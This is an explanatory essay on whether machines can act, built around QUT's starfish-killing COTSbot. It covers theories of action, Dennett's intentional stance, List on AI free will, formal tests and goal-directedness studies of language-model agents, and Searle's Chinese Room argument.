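# Can Machines Act? Agency, Participation and Intentionality in Machines and Ecosystems

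## What it means to say that a machine acts

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Most people think humans and at least some animals have agency. Engineers now speak of software agents and autonomous robots, and some social theorists find agency in tools, rivers and power grids. The disagreement is partly about what these things can do, but more about what the word "agency" means. Theories of agency differ on what acting requires, so a machine may easily meet one theory's requirements and fall far short of another's. A robot with a single narrow job shows these differences well because its makers have described fairly exactly how it works.

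### A robot that kills starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to Australia's Great Barrier Reef and eats coral. In small numbers it does little damage, but an outbreak can strip a reef of 90 percent of its living coral, according to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Synthesis and Impact Report* (2025). Divers fight outbreaks by injecting the starfish one at a time. Each starfish needed ten or more injections until 2014, when researchers at James Cook University found a bile-salt poison that kills with one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs*, this made a robot practical because it no longer had to keep track of which starfish it had already injected.

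Matthew Dunbabin and Feras Dayoub, roboticists at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), built that robot and named it COTSbot after the initials of its target. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* describes a vehicle 1.35 metres long, weighing about 30 kilograms, that navigates a reef by itself and runs its detection on board.

Dunbabin's early program relied on the starfish's spiky texture, which some corals share, and reached only about 65 percent accuracy, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. The team switched to shape, structure and colour, and trained the software on pictures from cameras that divers carried. *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish* (Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke, 2015) describes one version. A random forest classifier, which pools the votes of many decision trees, gives the probability that a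 piece of the image shows a starfish. A particle filter then tracks many possible positions for the animal. As the camera moves, the filter shifts these positions to match the apparent motion of the scene, and gives more weight to those where the classifier's probability is high.

The robot's cameras work best about 1.1 metres above the coral, but its arm reaches only 0.9 metres. So to inject a starfish, the robot drops, fires the needle, retracts it and climbs back, which takes about five seconds by ASME's account. The injection kills the starfish within a day.

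QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018) reports a recognition rate of 99.4 percent for RangerBot, COTSbot's successor, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* gives that figure for COTSbot. Neither account breaks the figure down into missed starfish and false alarms, which matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when starfish are rare. Suppose a robot checks 10,000 objects, of which 100 are starfish, and errs on 0.6 percent of each kind. It will find about 99 of the starfish but also inject about 59 other objects. QUT maintains that the poison harms nothing else on the reef, but Dayoub still named avoiding false positives as the goal.

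People checked the robot's work closely at first. QUT (2015) announced that a human would verify every identification in the first reef trial, and that in doubtful cases the robot would take a photograph for someone to check later. According to Professional Engineering's *Underwater robot to tackle Great Barrier Reef pests*, a tether linked the robot to a boat, where the researchers looked through its cameras, verified each starfish and approved each injection beforehand. Once the robot had done well under supervision, they let it work by itself and monitored it. Ticha (2016), in *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*, reported that the trials were complete by October 2016. QUT wrote that RangerBot, too, can inject "once the identification is confirmed", but did not specify whether a person or the software confirms it.

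RangerBot weighs 15 kilograms and takes its instructions from a tablet. When it launched in August 2018, it still needed further testing and approvals. By December, QUT (2018) described a refitted version that spreads coral larvae, and QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* later set a goal of more than 200 units in use by 2025. RangerBot's use for killing starfish seems to have gone no further than trials. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online mention of it injecting starfish after 2018, though Dunn works for a firm with a competing drone. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation lists manual culling as the control program's only available method and classes robotics as a surveillance method. In March 2026, the Reef Authority, the government body that runs the program, had six vessels deployed, each with six to ten divers. Xinhua's *Scientists attract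 wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) confirms that control still relied on divers in December 2026.

### Five questions about one injection

Take a single injection from the trials, with the needle in and the starfish dying. One can ask at least five different things about the robot's part in it:

1. Does the robot cause the death?
2. Does it act?
3. Does it take part in the life of the reef?
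4. Are its internal states about starfish?
5. Can it answer for a mistake?

The robot easily counts as a cause of the starfish's death, because it injected the bile salts that killed it. But the bile salts and the researcher who approved the injection were also causes, so having a causal role does not distinguish the robot from the poison in its syringe.

Acting seems to require more than having an effect. People readily say that the robot stung the starfish, but would say only loosely that the syringe did. Theories of action are attempts to identify what difference, if any, explains this usage.

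Participation means taking part in a process whose course depends on one's contribution, and it requires no purpose. The starfish participates in the reef in this sense. Xinhua's *Crown-of-thorns starfish may help coral reef diversity* (2026) reports University of Sydney research in which living coral tissue remained after almost 75 percent of feeding events. The findings suggest that starfish at low densities keep dominant corals from taking over the space, which lets slower-growing species persist. A fleet of robots that thinned out the starfish would therefore influence which corals grow, though one prototype on trial hardly could. Whether changing a reef from outside counts as taking part in its life is a separate question.

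A laboratory test bears on whether the robot's states are about starfish. The team first tried the system on 3D-printed models. According to ASME, the software became so good at identifying real starfish that it rejected the models, so the researchers covered the floor with stickers made from divers' photographs, which the robot injected. One can say that the robot represented starfish and was wrong about the stickers, or equally that it responded to a pattern of light that the stickers had and the models lacked. On the second description, the robot made an error only relative to what the engineers wanted.

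Suppose COTSbot's needle lodges in a coral by mistake. Divers have to free it, and someone may correct the software, but correcting a machine is different from blaming it. A moral agent is something that can be held to moral requirements and blamed for breaking them, and hardly anyone thinks COTSbot is one. If no person seems fairly to blame for the harm either, philosophers say there is a responsibility gap.

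Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean answering yes to the others. The starfish takes part in the life of the reef, but nobody blames it for eating. A field guide is about starfish but does nothing to them. Most people think a cat acts when it stalks a bird, but the cat isn't accountable to anyone for it.

### A broad and a narrow sense of agency

In a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, in this sense, whenever one thing causes a change in another, the first is an agent and the second a "patient". Fire acts on the log it burns, COTSbot acts on the starfish, and the starfish acts on the coral. If agency meant only this, there would be little debate about whether machines can act.

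In the narrow sense, agency is the performance of intentional actions, which are done on purpose and usually for a reason. Many cases fall between the narrow and broad senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes the activity of fire from that of ants building a nest, and both from what people do intentionally, such as making a phone call. The robot is hard to place on this scale. Like the fire, it is not alive, but it searches and adjusts to what it finds, much as the ants do. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. That may well be right, but philosophers have treated the narrow sense most thoroughly and mostly define its rivals by contrast with it.

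### The burglar and the light switch

Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 gave the narrow sense its modern form, which philosophers call the standard conception of action. It holds that intentional action is more basic than action in general and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason.

An example from Davidson illustrates the first claim. You come home, flip a switch and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was in the house. You turned on the light intentionally. Alerting the burglar was unintentional, but it is still something you did. Anscombe and Davidson hold that this is one event with several descriptions, and that it counts as your action because it is intentional under at least one of them. Alvin Goldman instead counted separate actions, with turning on the light generating the alerting of the burglar. On both views,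 the unintentional action depends on an intentional one. If a sleeper's arm had knocked the switch, nobody would have acted in this sense, even though the light would still have alerted the burglar.

A person's action can thus extend to its distant consequences, a feature Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect. This also holds when the consequences come about through a machine. In the supervised trials, a researcher looked at a particular starfish and approved the injection, so the researcher killed that starfish intentionally. When the robot worked alone, the people who launched it intended starfish in the area to die, but had no intention about any particular one. If the robot had injected some other animal by mistake, they would have done that too, just as you unintentionally alerted the burglar. All of this can be true even if the robot is no more an agent than the light switch. Whether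 the robot itself also acts depends on whether anything it does is intentional under some description, and the standard conception leaves open what that requires.

### The standard theory and its difficulty

The standard theory of action fills the gap with causes. In one formula:

*An event is an agent's intentional action if and only if mental states of that agent which give a reason for it cause it in the right way.*

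In Davidson's early version, the mental states are a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. They must cause the action, because a person can have a reason to do something and yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber wanting a haircut. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, Davidson argued, the difference can only be that his desire for a haircut and the matching belief caused him to go.

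The difficulty lies in the words "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A chain can also become deviant after the person acts. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

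Defenders of the theory have tried several repairs, none of which has ended the debate. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the action, with no attack of nerves in between. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's movement fails this test because the hands would have opened the same way on a stickier rope. Harry Frankfurt objected to the emphasis on what comes before an action and held that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening. For cases like the pigs, Mele and Paul Moser require, roughly, that the outcome follow the agent's plan.

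Deviant causal chains can occur in machines too. Suppose a faulty COTSbot drew so much current on detecting a starfish that its needle fired by accident and happened to hit. An engineer would call that a malfunction, even though the detection caused a successful injection. In normal operation, the tracker that Dayoub and colleagues describe keeps revising its estimate of the starfish's position, which is the kind of sensitivity Peacocke and Bishop ask for. A well-built robot may therefore satisfy the clause that gives philosophers the most trouble. It is doubtful whether it satisfies the other clause, which requires something in the robot that deserves to be called a belief, desire or intention.

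One way around that doubt is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. Another is to limit the standard theory's scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency points out that the theory need only account for one central kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds, such as the minimal agency of organisms that have no mental representations. A robot that does not meet the standard theory's conditions could then still be an agent of a simpler kind.

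### Intention, intentional action and intentionality

The terms *intentional action* and *intention* sound alike, which causes much confusion here. An intentional action is an event, such as turning on a light on purpose. An intention is a state of mind, and it can exist without any action, as when someone intends to see the dentist next month and then forgets. Michael Bratman argued that intentions are not just desires combined with beliefs. You may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet stay at home until you form the intention to go.

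*Intentionality* is the property of being about something or directed at it. Intentions have it, but so do beliefs, fears and memories, which need not lead to action. A belief that there is a starfish under the ledge is about a starfish, whatever the believer plans to do. Writers on action sometimes also use "intentionality" to mean being done on purpose. Logicians use a separate word, "intensional" with an s, for contexts where it matters how a thing is described. "She did it intentionally" is such a context, as the burglar case shows.

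On the standard theory, the robot can act intentionally only if some of its states have intentionality, because intentional action requires beliefs and desires, which are always about something. The reverse does not hold, since COTSbot's detector could be about starfish in the fullest sense even if the robot intended nothing.

### Relations and objects

Two families of views in recent philosophy and social theory depart from the standard theory, which locates agency inside the agent. Relational positions hold that what a thing is, or what it can do, comes from its relations to other things. On such a view, the power to kill starfish belongs jointly to the robot, the poison, the divers' photographs and the researchers on the boat, and it makes little sense to ask what the robot does by itself.

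Object-oriented positions hold that each thing has a reality of its own beyond all its relations and effects. On this view, a robot idle in a shed is as real as one working on the reef, and neither the starfish it injects nor the engineers who built it ever encounter all of it.

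## Acting for reasons: beliefs, desires and the intentional stance

On the standard theory, a machine acts intentionally only if its own beliefs and desires cause what it does. We usually work out what people believe and want by watching what they do, listening to what they say and asking which beliefs and desires would make sense of it, rather than by examining their brains. Daniel Dennett proposed treating machines the same way, and much of the later work on whether machines act for reasons builds on or disputes his proposal.

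### Predicting by reasons

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. For example, you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

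The main rule for attributing beliefs is that a system believes every truth relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. On this approach, COTSbot wants to kill starfish and believes there is a starfish wherever its camera has clearly seen one, so it will descend and inject it. When it injected a sticker in the laboratory, it falsely believed the sticker was a starfish because it had correctly detected a starfish's shape and colour.

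Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is just to be an intentional system, which is a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance. If he is right, a machine whose behaviour is predictable in this way has the beliefs and desires that the standard theory requires.

The intentional stance is useful, though, only if it helps us predict something we didn't already know. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. From this we can correctly predict that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. In chess, by contrast, an opponent often has dozens of legal moves, and asking what a rational player would want narrows them to perhaps half a dozen.

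### Clever Martians

One objection to the intentional stance is that it makes belief relative to the observer. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle, including the closing value of the Dow Jones index days ahead. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. It seems to follow that we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

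Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by phone, they could predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they would not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, because each would have placed the same order.

In another of Dennett's cases, a woman answers the phone, learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her side of the call predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the car's every turn and near-collision, and would find the human's success baffling. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it would work is an objective fact.

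Dennett concedes that when people contradict or deceive themselves, two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well, and then there is no fact about which is correct. His view is still a mild form of realism, because he holds that the patterns exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Later summaries sometimes omit this realism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents the stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications.

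### The thermostat

A thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 18. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and believes the boiler will warm it, and would therefore predict that it will turn the boiler on. An old mechanical model can also be described physically. A metal strip bends as it cools and closes a contact, which completes the boiler's circuit. Both descriptions predict that the boiler will come on at the same temperature.

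If you hold a candle under the thermostat, you can predict from the diagram that the strip will bend back and the boiler will stay off, however cold the room gets. To predict this from the intentional stance, you have to add that the candle has fooled the thermostat, which you know only because you know about the strip. If a wire comes loose, you will predict the result correctly from the diagram but not from the stance. Anything you can predict from the stance you can also predict from the diagram, which is hardly more difficult to use. Dennett grants that for such a simple device the stance is a crutch for people who aren't good with machines.

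Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests why the intentional stance works better for animals than for thermostats. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food groups them together. A single mechanism already covers every case in which we might say that a thermostat wanted the room warmer, so talk of wanting does not unify those cases any further.

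Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system, though a degenerate one. Even saying that it believes the room is too cold credits it with too much, since the same control could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose we add an eye that recognises shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Its wiring diagram would become enormous, but describing what it wants and believes would take only a few more sentences. Dennett thinks there is no single point in this series of additions at which real belief begins.

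Many philosophers find this too generous. Dennett himself says the strategy works, at least a little, on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning. He answers that these differ from a human being in degree, though the difference is very great. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, doubts that a category running from insects to adult humans would support many interesting generalisations, and looks for narrower conditions. O'Brien argues that an intentional agent, unlike a bee that keeps flying towards nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier, must be able to get around obstacles and revise its information rationally. It must also have desires, and some independence from those that nature or a designer gave it.

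Even this may not be enough. O'Brien describes a computer in which a built-in desire has an 80 percent chance of being suppressed and a 20 percent chance of guiding what the computer does. The designer no longer settles each outcome, but it isn't clear that the computer controls it either. Defenders of the standard theory reply that, once a system's psychology is rich enough, its being in control consists in its mental states guiding its behaviour in the right way. COTSbot is too simple for this dispute to arise. Its tracker revises its estimates, but nothing in its makers' descriptions suggests that the robot could set aside the aim of injecting starfish. We can predict its behaviour about as well from a page describing its detector, tracker and needle as from talk of what it wants.

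### A language model in a maze

In current commercial usage, an AI agent is usually a language model inside a program that lets it take one action after another. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) gives the example of Clawdbot, an assistant that keeps its memory between sessions, uses software tools and starts subtasks by itself. Controlled experiments on such open-ended work are hard to run, so researchers often study agents on smaller tasks.

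In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues put GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in a maze. The model received the whole map as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the route, and the model had to walk over a key before it could pass. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and on average 98.7 percent of its moves were optimal.

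Anyone can predict this from the intentional stance. The agent wants to reach the goal and believes that the door is locked and that the key will open it, so it will fetch the key first, even if that means moving away from the goal. The same reasoning works for every map. The model's nearest equivalent to a wiring diagram is a list of about 20 billion numbers. To predict a move from those, you would have to carry out the model's own calculations, and repeat them for each new map.

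A sceptic could offer a shorter mechanical description that mentions no beliefs, such as "it takes the shortest route to the goal by way of the key and the door". This is accurate, but it describes the behaviour by what the behaviour achieves, so it arguably still relies on the idea of a goal.

### From useful description to real capacity

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) accepts Dennett's method but rejects the claim that being an agent is just being interpretable as one. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Similarly, gravity's success in explaining how things move is evidence that gravity exists. So if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one.

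List uses this method to ask whether an AI system could have free will, which on this account requires three things:

1. *Intentional agency*: the system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. *Causal control*: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

On the first condition, List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about. He borrows from Levinstein and Herrmann the point that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so training that rewards only prediction could produce belief-like states as a by-product. This is his reply to the objection that a language model merely continues text in statistically likely ways and gives different users inconsistent answers. Whether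 training has produced such states is largely an empirical question. A complete description of the algorithm would not rule out beliefs, just as a complete description of a person's neurons would not.

The second condition looks harder for a computer to meet, because the exact state of a deterministic machine fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different electronic states fit the description "has read the map and wants to reach the goal", and some may lead to a step left while others lead to a step right. Both steps are therefore possible at the level of agents. A coarse description of a cloud may leave its future open too, but List also requires that the system be best explained as choosing between options, and nobody explains clouds that way. Explanations of what agents do, by contrast, normally presuppose options. For example,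 when we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we are asking why it drove on rather than stopping.

Causal control requires two counterfactuals to be true. For example, you raise your arm in a committee because you intend to vote yes. Without the intention you wouldn't have raised it, and with the same intention in similar circumstances you would have raised it again. The exact state of your neurons is too specific to count as the controlling cause, since you would also have raised your arm if a few of them had fired differently. An AI system meets the condition if its behaviour depends in the same systematic way on what it represents and aims at. List adds that people want AI systems whose decisions they can understand, which gives designers a reason to build systems that meet all three conditions.

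List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat and a simple chess computer don't meet this condition, because a mechanical account explains them just as well. List compares the many AI systems that do nothing until prompted to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for a time. List doesn't claim that any present system has free will, and holds that having it would not make a system conscious or a moral agent.

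The weak point of List's test is the phrase "best explained". If engineers found a short, accurate account of how language models choose their moves, the case for agency would weaken on this test, even though the models had not changed. List can reply that this is normal, since evidence can change while the facts stay the same. Dennett treats the success of the intentional stance as decisive, so he can reply only that the old pattern still exists alongside the new explanation.

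### Two formal tests

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between explanations into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does. An "agent" has a goal and mostly picks the best available move towards it. Each hypothesis gives some probability to the moves an observer has seen. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

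*P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves, if agent) ÷ [P(moves, if agent) + P(moves, if device)]*

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
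|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, but only just |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the two numbers differ by 6.85, and *e* to the power 6.85 is about 940. The moves were therefore about 940 times as probable if the triangle was an agent, which makes the probability that it was one about 99.9 percent. A simple rule explains the path of the triangle that turned at walls far better than a desire to avoid them does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

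Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective, because it depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely the observer thought each one was beforehand. They concede more to the worry about observers than Dennett does, but they also show exactly where two observers differ.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop anything, and it would be no different if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

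Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by arriving there when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

*Choose right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70*

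*Choose left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30*

So the mouse should go right. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two results swap and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time. A mouse that went right from habit would keep going right in both cases.

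The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose an experimenter hands out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if the heater were rewired to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The same seems true of COTSbot, which would keep injecting its poison if the poison stopped working, although its engineers would stop sending the robot out.

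*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency" and notes that AI researchers generally require less of an agent than researchers who study people do. The definition is still strict enough that, according to Kenton and colleagues, a program is generally not an agent once its training has finished, because it can no longer adapt. They do count the training process as an agent. Language models complicate this because they can read about a change and respond to it without further training.

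### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Arghal and colleagues made roughly this kind of change when they removed the door from their maze but left the key, which then had no use. The agent had picked up the key in every run with the door, but did so in only 17 percent of runs without it. Its behaviour changed with the key's usefulness, even though its training was over.

The key still attracted the agent. In the maze without a door, 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in an identical maze without the key. One can say that the agent had a weak desire for keys, or that it had learned a habit from text in which keys are usually worth having. These runs don't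 show which description is correct.

The agent was otherwise fairly consistent. The researchers ran it on 300 mazes, ten times each, and it made more mistakes as the mazes got larger and more cluttered. When they rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance did not change significantly. That suggests it was responding to the task rather than to the appearance of particular layouts.

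Scores like these mix up how hard a system tries with how capable it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved:

*Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)*

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the models could measure them as often as they liked, but each measurement was noisy. Choosing blocks at random gives towers with an average height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

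They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The tests date from March and April 2025, and models have changed a great deal since, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The measure is also limited because it captures how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal, however few those abilities are. A working thermostat would presumably score close to 1, since it does everything it can to keep the room at the set temperature.

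Chiappetta and Mahari use a notion of intention closer to the one courts infer from conduct. They propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. The average would help determine how much human oversight the system needs. They estimate a score of about 3 for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts, but have not yet tested the method on real systems.

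### Looking inside

For a realist about the mind, no behavioural score can determine whether a machine has beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory think that beliefs and desires can be correctly attributed only to something with internal states that have the right content. Davidson was stricter and thought that having beliefs requires competence in a language, which would exclude cats as well as COTSbot.

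Dennett reverses the order, arguing that an inner state counts as a representation only because of its role in guiding the behaviour of an intentional system. We therefore have to find the pattern in the behaviour before we can identify representations inside the system. Dennett thought it plausible that brains store something like sentences, but he regarded this as a further hypothesis, and disproving it would not show that people have no beliefs.

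Researchers can now look for such states in language models. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze the agent was moving through, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's moves broadly agreed with this information. List cites similar work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that track places and dates.

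This is incomplete evidence for something belief-like. A probe can recover information that the model never uses, and broad agreement between map and moves doesn't prove that the map caused the moves. A language model's apparent beliefs may also be unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion but warns that a change of context easily alters these beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A probe might therefore find a state that belongs to the role and disappears when the model stops playing it.

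*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. The exceptions include theories that require a humanlike internal organisation, which language agents may well lack.

Another approach is to build "belief" and "desire" states into the machine from the start. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents that store their estimate of the world and their preferred outcomes as separate sets of probabilities and calculate each action from both, so an observer can identify which "belief" and which "desire" produced a given action. A realist can still ask what makes those numbers a belief about, say, a maze, since they could equally well represent something else.

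## Whether a machine's states can be about anything

A set of numbers that represents a maze for one user could represent a seating plan for another. But your belief that there is a burglar downstairs seems to be about a burglar, however anyone else interprets it. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentionality" for this property of being about something. Fear has it too, since fear is always fear of something, though the thing need not exist. You can be afraid of a burglar who isn't there. According to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, he claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and nothing else does.

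If that is strictly true, a machine with states about starfish has a mind. But maps and field guides are about things too, and they have no minds. The usual answer is to distinguish two kinds of aboutness. A state has original intentionality if it is about something by itself, and derived intentionality if it is about something because of its makers or users. A drawing in a field guide is about the crown-of-thorns starfish because people drew it and use it to recognise the animal. COTSbot's detector has at least derived intentionality, since its engineers read its output as "starfish". The dispute is over whether any machine can have original intentionality.

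### Searle's room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could also give answers of this sort. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing such a program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he returns are answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a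 word of them.

One can set out the argument like this:

1. A program works on symbols purely by their form.
2. Form does not fix meaning.
3. A state with original intentionality has a meaning of its own.
4. So running a program is not enough to give a machine original intentionality.

The first premise is close to a definition of a program and the third to a definition of original intentionality, so the argument depends mainly on the second. The room is meant to support that premise, because the man has everything the program supplies and still lacks the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a similar case that Alan Turing described in 1948. A person could follow written instructions and produce good chess moves, such as "N–QB7", without knowing that chess exists.

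Searle's conclusion is narrower than it is often taken to be. He accepts that machines can think, because brains are machines that do, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours might think too. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. He believes thinking depends on the brain's causal powers, but he doesn't identify which ones.

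A system may also lack understanding and still have states that are about something. A mouse can't follow a story about a restaurant, but it may well have states about cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle later restated his conclusion about understanding in terms of consciousness and intentionality, a change his original argument does not directly support.

#### The system and the robot

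One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender of the reply could say that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed in him. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were sufficient for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

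This answer is weaker than the original story. It assumes that no part of the man can understand what he doesn't, but parts often have properties that the whole lacks, such as a liver cell's ability to divide. The philosopher David Cole reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. If the neurons understood only Chinese, they would find it hard to believe that together they produced someone who understands only English. Cole's case suggests that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that the system in the room doesn't understand it, though it doesn't prove that the system understands anything.

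Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. COTSbot is roughly such a machine. Searle notes that the critics already concede that handling symbols isn't enough, since they add causal links to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

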